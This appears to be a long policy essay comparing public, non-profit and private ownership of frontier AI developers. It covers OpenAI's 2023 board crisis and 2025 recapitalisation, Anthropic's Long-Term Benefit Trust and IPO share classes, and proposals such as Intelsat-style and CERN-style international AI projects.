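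The private companies reduced deaths largely by investing and connecting more homes. Public companies had invested too little, so their customers suffered from a lack of service. Opponents of private AI development worry more about harm that the service itself causes, and connecting more customers would not reduce that harm.

Later evidence on water is mixed. Clarke, Kosec and Wallsten (2009) studied Argentina, Bolivia and Brazil in *Has Private Participation in Water and Sewerage Improved Coverage?* Connections increased after private companies arrived, but they increased by similar amounts in places without private companies. In 2006, Argentina's government cancelled the largest contract, in Buenos Aires, and gave the service to a new state company.

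### Non-profit nursing homes and hospitals

Nursing homes are a good test of Hansmann's argument that non-profits have less reason to cheat customers who cannot judge quality. Many residents are too frail or confused to compare homes or complain, and their relatives see only part of the care.

*Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies published between 1965 and 2003, most of them American. In 40 studies, all statistically significant differences favoured non-profit homes, while in three they all favoured for-profit homes. The remaining studies had less consistent results.

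A review of nursing-home studies combined the results for the four most common measures of quality. Non-profit homes had about 11 per cent more staff or better-qualified staff than for-profit homes, and the odds that a resident had pressure sores were about 9 per cent lower. Non-profits also used fewer physical restraints and had fewer faults in government inspections, but chance could explain both differences. No study in the review assigned residents to homes at random, so healthier or richer residents may account for part of the non-profits' advantage.

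The difference among hospitals is smaller. An earlier meta-analysis by Devereaux and colleagues (2002) covered 15 studies, with more than 26,000 American hospitals and 38 million patients. Adults in private for-profit hospitals had about a 2 per cent higher risk of death than similar patients in private non-profit ones. A gap of that size means many deaths across so many patients, but it is small enough that unmeasured differences between patients could explain it.

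For-profit owners also differ from one another. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied American nursing homes bought by private equity funds, which usually buy companies partly with borrowed money and aim to sell them within a few years. It estimated that private equity ownership raised short-term mortality among Medicare patients by 10 per cent. Most of the other homes were also for-profit, so a short investment horizon and heavy debt may do more harm than the profit motive alone.

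### When the state regulates its own industry

A government that owned a frontier AI developer would probably also have to regulate it. The United States tried a similar combination in nuclear power. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the work of the wartime Manhattan Project, and in 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. A LessWrong *Book Review* of a history of nuclear safety describes the commission's "dual mandate" to support the new industry with money and research while writing the rules that protected the public from it. If the commission made a strict rule, it could slow the growth it was supposed to encourage.

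The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave the development of nuclear power to one new agency and made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the safety regulator (Rothwell, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*, 1992). It is hard to say how much this separation itself achieved, because regulation was already becoming more demanding around 1970 (*Uranium Triangle*, 2022), and a 1971 court decision had made reactors subject to environmental impact statements.

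The new regulator was independent, but Rothwell writes that a rapidly changing industry and a series of accidents overwhelmed its staff. The accidents included a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, a plant owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, and the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which private utilities owned.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no authority over the government's own weapons plants. The plants stayed with the development agency until 1977, when they passed to the new Department of Energy. One of them was Rocky Flats, near Denver, which made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons from the 1950s. The government owned the site and contracted first Dow Chemical and then Rockwell International to run it. After a large fire in 1969, outside scientists tested soil beyond the fence and found plutonium, much of it from leaking waste drums rather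 than the fire.

For years the Department of Energy maintained that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its weapons plants from hazardous-waste law. A federal court rejected that claim in 1984, in a case about a plant in Tennessee. In June 1989 agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats. Rockwell, which had run the plant under contract, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million, but no department official faced charges. If the department had run the plant with its own staff, prosecutors would have had no company to punish, and any fine would have moved money only within the government.

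No private company made plutonium cores as its own business, so nobody can say whether private ownership would have been safer. Military secrecy and the arms race may have done more damage than state ownership did. But a state AI laboratory that worked on weapons or cyberattacks would probably also operate in secret and in an arms race.

### What applies to AI

Konisky and Teodoro could count missed water samples because the law sets what a utility must test and how often. Engineers have also known for decades how contaminated water makes people ill. Tests for dangerous AI abilities are less settled, so a developer could pass all of them and still release a dangerous model. A low count of violations would therefore be weaker evidence of safety for an AI developer than for a water utility.

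Hausman notes that the most important danger in the nuclear industry, a catastrophic accident, cannot be measured directly. She assumes that plants with fewer small incidents also have a lower risk of disaster. This is plausible for reactors, where a known sequence of equipment failures can lead to a meltdown. For AI, nobody has shown that a developer with few minor incidents is less likely to cause a major one.

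Konisky and Teodoro's theory also assumes that the regulator knows exactly who is breaking the rules, so their results are of little use in judging the main safety advantage that state ownership might have in AI, which is access to information that a company could hide. Their argument about enforcement applies more readily to AI. A regulator that wanted to stop a state AI project would have to confront another part of the government, and a project that ministers considered vital to national security would have even stronger allies than the Tennessee Valley Authority had.

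City utilities break rules partly because politicians dislike raising water charges. This may not apply to a national AI project, which might have a generous budget, at least at first. But while a water utility usually has no competitor in its own town, a state AI laboratory could be racing private companies or other countries and might skip tests to save time.

Hausman's explanation would apply to private AI developers only if unsafe conduct quickly cost them income. A reactor stops earning as soon as it shuts down, but an AI company can keep collecting subscriptions while some customers use its model for fraud or cyberattacks. Regulators could change that by promptly suspending unsafe models, much as the nuclear regulator can close a plant.

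The nursing-home evidence gives some support to the case for non-profit AI developers, because AI customers also struggle to judge quality. But a nursing home can cover most of its costs with residents' fees and public insurance, whereas a frontier developer has to raise large sums before it earns anything.

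## Has non-profit control of AI companies held?

OpenAI began with donations and turned to investors when the donations fell short. Its non-profit board kept the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. The board used that power once, in November 2023, and reversed the decision within five days. Anthropic was never a non-profit, but in 2023 it gave a trust the right to elect a growing share of its directors. The trust has not yet had a public dispute with management.

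### Why OpenAI took investors

Donors pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, but the non-profit eventually received only about $130 million. Elon Musk gave $38 million of it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). In early 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into his car company, Tesla. Sam Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, rejected the idea, and Musk left the board that year.

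OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, saying it would need to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. A non-profit can't sell shares in its future profits or pay its researchers in stock, as rival employers do. The subsidiary could offer investors and staff capped returns, and OpenAI set the cap for the first investors at 100 times their investment. If one of them put in $10 million and the stake earned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get the other $4 billion.

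The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of its directors could have a financial stake in the company, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In its agreement with investors, OpenAI told them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, much of it as time on Microsoft's computers. It received a share of future profits and a licence to OpenAI's technology, but no seat on the board. Investors therefore had no vote on who ran the company. By 2023, however, OpenAI relied on Microsoft for nearly all its compute, and many OpenAI staff held valuable stakes in the company.

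### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. The four were Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They said Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples. Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day.

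No one had the legal power to overrule the board. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and some reportedly considered suing, but they had signed an agreement that put the mission before their profits. Talks over the weekend failed, and the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory.

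More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. The staff also had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

The employees' threat to leave defeated the board, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat credible. Normally 700 people can't move to a new employer together and carry on the same work, but Microsoft had the computers, the money and a licence to the technology. The directors could keep Altman out only by risking the loss of nearly everyone who knew how to build the models. Toner reportedly told executives that even the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission, but the rest of the board did not risk it.

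Late on 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a law firm had investigated the dismissal for the new board.

According to OpenAI's summary of that investigation, the directors had lost trust in Altman but had not acted out of concern about product safety. This limits what can be concluded from the episode, because employees who defended a popular chief executive against an unexplained dismissal might have behaved differently if the board had shown them evidence of a dangerous model. But a board with good evidence would still have faced the same financial incentives and offer from Microsoft.

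### The October 2025 recapitalisation

Investors in OpenAI's later funding rounds wanted ordinary shares without a limit on profits. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for the money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The Japanese investor SoftBank then led a $40 billion round that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

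OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its non-profit would receive shares and give up control of the company. The plan needed the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to approve it or at least not oppose it. Both have the power to protect charitable assets. After discussions with them, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control.

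The recapitalisation took effect on 28 October 2025. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and staff and other investors the rest. The Foundation also got a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In exchange, it gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. If OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders hoped, the Foundation will probably receive much less than it would have under the 2019 terms.

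The OpenAI Foundation holds a special Class N share that gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, an opinion piece by Bracy and Orson Aguilar (Bracy, 2026). The Foundation could sell its whole 26 per cent stake and keep that control. The share also gives it sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term that the company's articles do not define. Bracy and Aguilar describe these formal powers as very strong, although they belong to a coalition of more than 50 organisations that campaigned against the restructuring.

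OpenAI made commitments to the two attorneys general in return for their agreement not to object. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) also lists a promise to stay in California and a guarantee that the charity's assets will serve their intended purpose.

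The overlap between the two boards weakens these safeguards. When the recapitalisation took effect, everyone on the Foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired the safety committee. The commitments required only two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, and allowed a year to arrange it. The Foundation's directors therefore supervise decisions that most of them have already made as directors of the company, and to block a product launch they had approved, they would have to admit a mistake.

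Bracy reported in July 2026 that the California attorney general's office had an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. The office disclosed the investigation in its reply to the coalition's request for public records.

### What the Musk verdict decided

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and later added Microsoft. He argued that his donations had supported a charity and that the defendants had stolen it by turning it into a business. He asked the court to undo the change. OpenAI replied that it had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a non-profit, and that building advanced AI required far more money than donors would give.

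The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, so the decision lay with the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted the verdict and dismissed the case.

A statute of limitations gives a claimant a fixed time to sue after they learned, or reasonably should have learned, of a harm. International Business Times Australia gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third. The first two dates fit limits of three and two years before August 2024, when Musk sued. The third fits a three-year limit before November 2024, when he added Microsoft to the suit. The jury concluded that any harm to him had come before the cut-off dates, which is plausible because OpenAI publicly announced its capped-profit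 company in March 2019.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI held Musk's money in a charitable trust or whether it broke that trust (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers had called his chances on that question a toss-up when she refused to block the restructuring in March 2025. The verdict does not show that the conversion was lawful or bind the attorneys general, who were not parties.

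Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Reports from the following summer describe his intention but mention no filing in this case. They also cover a separate appeal to that court by his company xAI, over trade secrets about data centres. If Musk appeals and wins, the most likely result is further argument over the dates or a new trial, so the courts could take years to decide the charitable trust question.

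### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's seven founders, most of them former OpenAI employees, set it up as a company in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) sets out the original plan. The trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. They would also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so the trustees manage it to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit named people.

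The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. This protects them from investors, but it also means nobody outside the Trust can vote them out for doing too little.

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, its board had seven seats. Ordinary shareholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and preferred shareholders elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the Trust, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat was vacant in early October 2026, so the Trust controlled a majority of the seats but had elected only half of the directors. The chief executive had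 the deciding vote in a tie.

### The founders' share

Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document that an American company files before it sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. It has five classes of shares, and as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out, only one was for sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as follows:

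| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff and others | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters | No |
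| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic added the Class F share late. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the seven S-1 drafts the company filed and found no founder share in the first. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that, before the sale, the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the new arrangement.

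The Trust still elects four of the seven directors. All shareholders with general voting rights elect the other three, but the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, so they can decide the result however many Class A shares public investors buy.

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so Dario Amodei doesn't control it alone. Four of the seven founders can normally decide how all of the share's votes are cast. If the founders can't form a majority, those votes generally split in the same proportion as the votes of Class A shareholders. For example, if Class A holders voted 60 to 40 for a proposal, the Class F votes would also split 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass.

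The founders' control has no expiry date, but Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, explains that it starts to lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. After a further 450 days, the company takes back the share without paying for it, and Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors. The board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so that a hostile investor could not replace all the directors at once, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

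### Who can overrule the Trust?

Critics asked this question long before the sale. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch complained that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. The company had acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

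loops found no such route in the company charter that was in force in early October 2026. The charter allowed shareholders to convert the Class T share into an ordinary one, but only if the Trust agreed. Any way to abolish the Trust against its will therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Anthropic's S-1 appears to give the founders and employees together the power to overrule the Trust, according to a close reading by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If he is right, outside investors can't remove the Trust by themselves, so it is safer from them than its critics feared. But the founders run the company, and employees own shares in it. OpenAI's staff and chief executive defeated the board by threatening to leave, whereas the same groups at Anthropic would have a formal vote.

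Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety. The S-1 lists AI safety as one of four kinds of expertise that trustees should have, alongside national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, whose members were Narasimhan and Liddell when the company filed the S-1.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO in history. OpenAI had filed initial paperwork for a listing by July 2026 but does not appear to have sold shares to the public since.

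### The withdrawn pledge to pause

In its safety policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready. It dropped the promise in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The company argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker safeguards would keep going and set the pace. It also said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and no company could meet the strictest security standards without outside help.

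The first of these reasons is direct evidence of competitive pressure, since it means that what Anthropic will do for safety depends on how close its rivals are. The reason may also be correct, because a lone pause might achieve little if other companies would reach the same capabilities a few months later. But a developer can nearly always find a competitor close behind, so a promise with this exception is unlikely to restrain it when competition is tight. The Trust could not have prevented the change directly, because the pledge was a company policy that the board could amend after consulting the trustees.

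On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei made a stronger-sounding promise that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, though it would admit outside evaluators on its own. Amodei's promise does not give the Trust or anyone else a new power to enforce a delay.

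### A dispute over a profitable model

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each finish a new model that their managers expect to earn $5 billion in three months. Tests suggest that each model could help criminals attack hospitals' computer systems. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust each want a three-month delay to fix the problem, but management and investors refuse.

At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee can order the company not to release a model. If managers ignore the order, the Foundation can replace the company's directors, and the new directors can dismiss the chief executive. The attorneys general could also go to court to enforce OpenAI's commitments. Investors can't vote out the Foundation's directors, and they would find it hard to complain about lost profits because the company agreed not to consider shareholders' returns in safety decisions.

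Management's best legal argument would be that the dispute concerns business rather than "safety and security", a term the articles leave open. Management could also repeat the tactics of November 2023 outside the courts, with staff threatening to resign and investors refusing to fund the next round. Under an agreement of October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, so it could again offer staff a place to continue their work. The Foundation would also need directors willing to overrule the company's managers, and most of its directors also sit on the company board that supervises those managers.

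Anthropic's Trust cannot order a delay. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust also can't dismiss the chief executive directly. It has to act through the four directors it elects. If all four vote for a delay, they outvote the other three, and they can dismiss the chief executive if he disobeys. If one of the four seats is vacant, the vote could tie at three to three. Under the charter in force before the listing, Dario Amodei would have decided the matter.

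The four directors might also side with management. The Trust could remove them and elect others, but the model might be on sale by then. The trustees therefore need early notice of a planned release, but they have a right to advance notice of only certain decisions.

The founders can't use their 50.1 per cent to remove the Trust's directors, but if Mowshowitz has read the S-1 correctly, they could ask employees to join them in overruling the Trust itself. Those employees would have a financial reason to agree, because a delay announced before they can sell most of their shares could lower the price they get. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell most of their shares.

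Public investors could sell their shares, and large ones could sue. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose, if together they own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's directors would have a good defence if they delayed a model for safety, because the company's prospectus warned investors that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities. People the model might harm cannot bring such a case.

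| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Can the guardian stop the release itself? | Yes, through the Foundation's safety committee | No, only through directors it elects |
| Can it replace the directors? | Yes, nearly all of them | Yes, four of seven |
| How independent is it of management? | Weakly: most Foundation directors also sat on the company's board in October 2025 | More strongly: the trustees have no financial interest and choose their own successors |
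| Who might overrule it formally? | A court, if the Foundation exceeded its powers | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| What informal pressure could defeat it? | Resignations, loss of funding, rival job offers | The same, plus a falling share price |

If management wants the delay and only the investors object, both structures protect management's decision. OpenAI's shareholders could not replace the board, and Anthropic's public shareholders could not outvote the founders. The structures give the public much weaker protection against an impatient chief executive.

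## How would a public AI developer be organised?

Like OpenAI and Anthropic, a public developer would need people to choose what to build, engineers to build it, someone to keep the model weights, and rules about who may use the model. It would not have the private investors who put pressure on those companies.

### National developers

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, proposed that the US government own and run AI systems alongside private ones. Under their proposal, the government would build data centres, run its own cloud service, organise public data for training and develop models for national security and other public purposes.

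Sitaraman and Pascal insist that government employees should do much of this work. In their view, decades of contracting have left agencies dependent on expensive consultants and led to failures such as the launch of the Affordable Care Act's insurance website. Staff who can build AI systems can also judge the ones that companies try to sell to the government. Sitaraman and Pascal take no position on whether developers should publish their models' weights.

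The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and companies, universities or other non-profits run all but one of them under contract. Congress funds the laboratories and the department sets their programmes, but the contractors employ the scientists at the laboratories they run.

The department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, comes closest to a state AI developer of this kind. Under the order, the department was to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, and to train models and AI agents for research in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. A month later the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

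The order therefore treats private developers as partners and calls for scientific tools rather than a general-purpose rival to ChatGPT. If a national laboratory built a frontier model, its contract would have to specify whether the contractor could copy the weights or use them elsewhere, and whether the contractor or the department is responsible for harm like the pollution at Rocky Flats.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose in *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (Schneier on Security, March 2026) that Canada's federal government pay for a free, fully open model and that universities and public agencies build and run it. Canada has already committed $2 billion over five years to computing for AI, and they fear that much of it will go to American companies. Their precedent is Apertus, a free model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September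 2025 with federal money.

They also want the public to decide how to license the model for sensitive work such as policing and medicine. These licences would be hard to enforce if the model were fully open, because the public developer could not switch off a copy running on someone else's computer and might never learn of a forbidden use.

OpenAI had flagged violent conversations that the perpetrator of a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had with ChatGPT, but it told the police only after the attack. Schneier and Sanders use this example against the company and think democratic institutions should decide how to handle such cases. A public agency could set a reporting rule for a chatbot it ran itself, though this would mean the state monitoring private conversations. Again, it could not apply the rule to people who had downloaded the model.

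The Public AI Network's white paper (2024) sets stricter conditions for public AI than the usual definition does. Access must be free or at cost, the public must have ultimate control, and funding and maintenance must be permanent, so that no private owner can later take over what the public paid for. A secret laboratory that built models only for the military would not meet the access condition, even if the state owned all its hardware.

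### A joint company or a joint laboratory

Canada, Japan and most European countries each spend public money on AI, but too little to compete with the leading American and Chinese companies. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such countries set up a company together, as France and Germany, later joined by Britain and Spain, did with Airbus to compete with Boeing.

Each country would choose a national body to take part. This could be a private company such as France's Mistral, a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN, or a new partnership. The joint company would share computing power, sell a single product and carry out pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The national bodies would then adapt the model to local languages and needs, and run it in their own data centres. Tan and colleagues compare these bodies to national airlines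 that all fly the same make of aircraft.

Governments could buy shares in the company, commit to buying its services, or give it access to public data and computers. The proposal does not specify the voting rules. It suggests starting with about four laboratories and choosing between a full merger, a co-operative, a looser federation and a custom structure.

To deal with governments that want jobs and contracts at home in return for their money, Tan and colleagues would set no permanent national quotas and would let managers make commercial decisions. They would also plan in advance how to close the company if it failed. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025), which announced the proposal on 1 September, says its team was already helping partners design the first steps.

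Under proposals for a "CERN for AI", countries would pool money in a research laboratory. CERN's member states pay according to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results generally available. An AI laboratory that copied these rules would give small states an equal say and let scientists everywhere use its findings. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering a CERN-inspired plan to spend up to €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years.

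Tan and colleagues think a research consortium would have the wrong incentives to make a product people use, and too little access to capital. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, raises a different objection in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield points out that CERN could include rival powers because particle physics has few military uses. Frontier AI has many, so members of an AI consortium would worry about espionage and would not want to publish everything.

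### An allied project led by the United States

Belfield takes the F-35 fighter programme as his model. The United States leads the programme, a private company is the main contractor, and allies share the costs. Allies that pay more get more of the technology and get it earlier. He suggests a similar partnership for frontier AI with countries such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

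Governments, technology companies and large investors would form a partnership to pay for a computing cluster, probably in the United States, and American security agencies would protect it. Private developers and cloud companies would do much of the technical work. The partnership would begin with a pilot and expand only if the pilot went well. Later it might absorb the remaining private projects, for instance by getting first claim on new chips.

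Belfield considers several voting systems, including one vote per state, as in the general conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and votes partly based on contributions, as at the World Bank. He expects the US government to reject any system in which votes could deadlock or go against the US. The US would more likely make the decisions itself and consult its allies, whose main protection would be their right to leave.

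That protection has some value while the project needs Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories. It would weaken once the cluster was complete, because an ally that left could not take its share of the computers home.

The project could run its models centrally and let people in member countries use them over the internet, or it could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country. Belfield compares the second method to a uranium enrichment plant that supplies power stations under inspection. Inspectors would have to check that no licensee copied the weights or retrained the model for dangerous purposes. Copying would be harder to detect than the removal of used uranium fuel, because inspectors can count fuel, but a copied file leaves the original in place.

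### How votes worked at Intelsat

Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran communications satellites, gave American allies a formal vote while the United States kept the lead. Its founding agreement took effect on 20 August 1964, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The members, which were the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, invested capital and paid for the service. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system.

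The best available account of Intelsat's voting is *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. A member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which helped the United States because of its calls to and from Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

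Forethought sets the initial American share at 60.1 per cent, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent. New members together could receive at most 17 per cent of the votes, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because a 17 per cent reduction would take the American share from 60.1 to 49.9 per cent, below the guaranteed minimum. An initial share of about 61 per cent would fit better.

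The United States could win an ordinary vote alone, but for fourteen important kinds of decision it also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes. If every European member had opposed a budget, the United States could not have approved it even with the support of Canada, Japan and Australia, which together had 8.5 per cent.

After 60 days without agreement, the threshold for budgets, contracts, launches and satellites fell to 8.5 per cent. The United States could then pass the budget if all three of those allies voted with it. The higher threshold still applied to the other important decisions, so a united Europe could block the United States on these until enough new members had joined to supply the missing votes. Nothing important could pass without American consent. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

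The allies accepted these terms partly because the agreement was temporary. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, the United States could have no more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the satellites. Management also passed from COMSAT to Intelsat over the following years. By then, however, Intelsat covered the whole world and had chosen the technology the American government wanted, satellites that stay above one point on the Earth.

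### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 Forethought turned this history into a draft plan, which it labelled as work in progress. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) names nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay one or more existing AI companies to build the models, and would ban frontier training outside the project. Votes would follow shares in the project instead of use:

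| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 per cent |
| The other eight founders together | 15 per cent |
| All countries that agree not to train frontier models | 10 per cent |
| Later members, including companies | 23 per cent, sold in stages |

A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into a model or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote, almost as much as all the other founders hold combined.

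But only countries would vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and those shares were left out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5 per cent. It would then pass the two-thirds mark by itself, and the only remaining check would be that five other founders would have to agree.

A vote has little force if the United States can seize the machines and carry on alone. Forethought therefore proposes to encrypt the weights and, if technically feasible, divide them among the founders so that no one could use them without the consent of two-thirds. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder could shut all of them down. The shutdown switches would have to work even if the host country tried to disable them.

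The draft AI treaty's timing is less favourable to the allies than Intelsat's was in 1964. Intelsat's members renegotiated within a decade, while there were still satellites to build. The AI treaty would postpone the permanent terms until five years after the project builds AGI, or until 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI is as powerful as Forethought expects, the most important decisions would already have been made under the temporary rules.

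A rival model, which its supporters call open global investment, would leave development with companies and encourage people and institutions around the world to buy their shares. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* argues that this would be more practical than copying CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is only a few years away. Intelsat's founders took two years to reach agreement after the American law that started the process, although there were few of them and one country controlled most of the technology.

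### A worldwide monopoly

The most restrictive design is the one in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a treaty that would make the consortium the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They suggest banning training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations outside the consortium. That is a tenth of the threshold in the superintelligence bill before Congress, and about a twentieth of what Belfield estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Member states would require cloud companies to block larger runs, and would lower the limit as training methods improved.

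Member states would support the consortium jointly. Its scientists would work in a guarded facility without an internet connection, perhaps in Singapore, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. They would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe before building anything stronger. *Taking control* (2023), which also argues for MAGIC, adds security clearances and regular tests for weaknesses.

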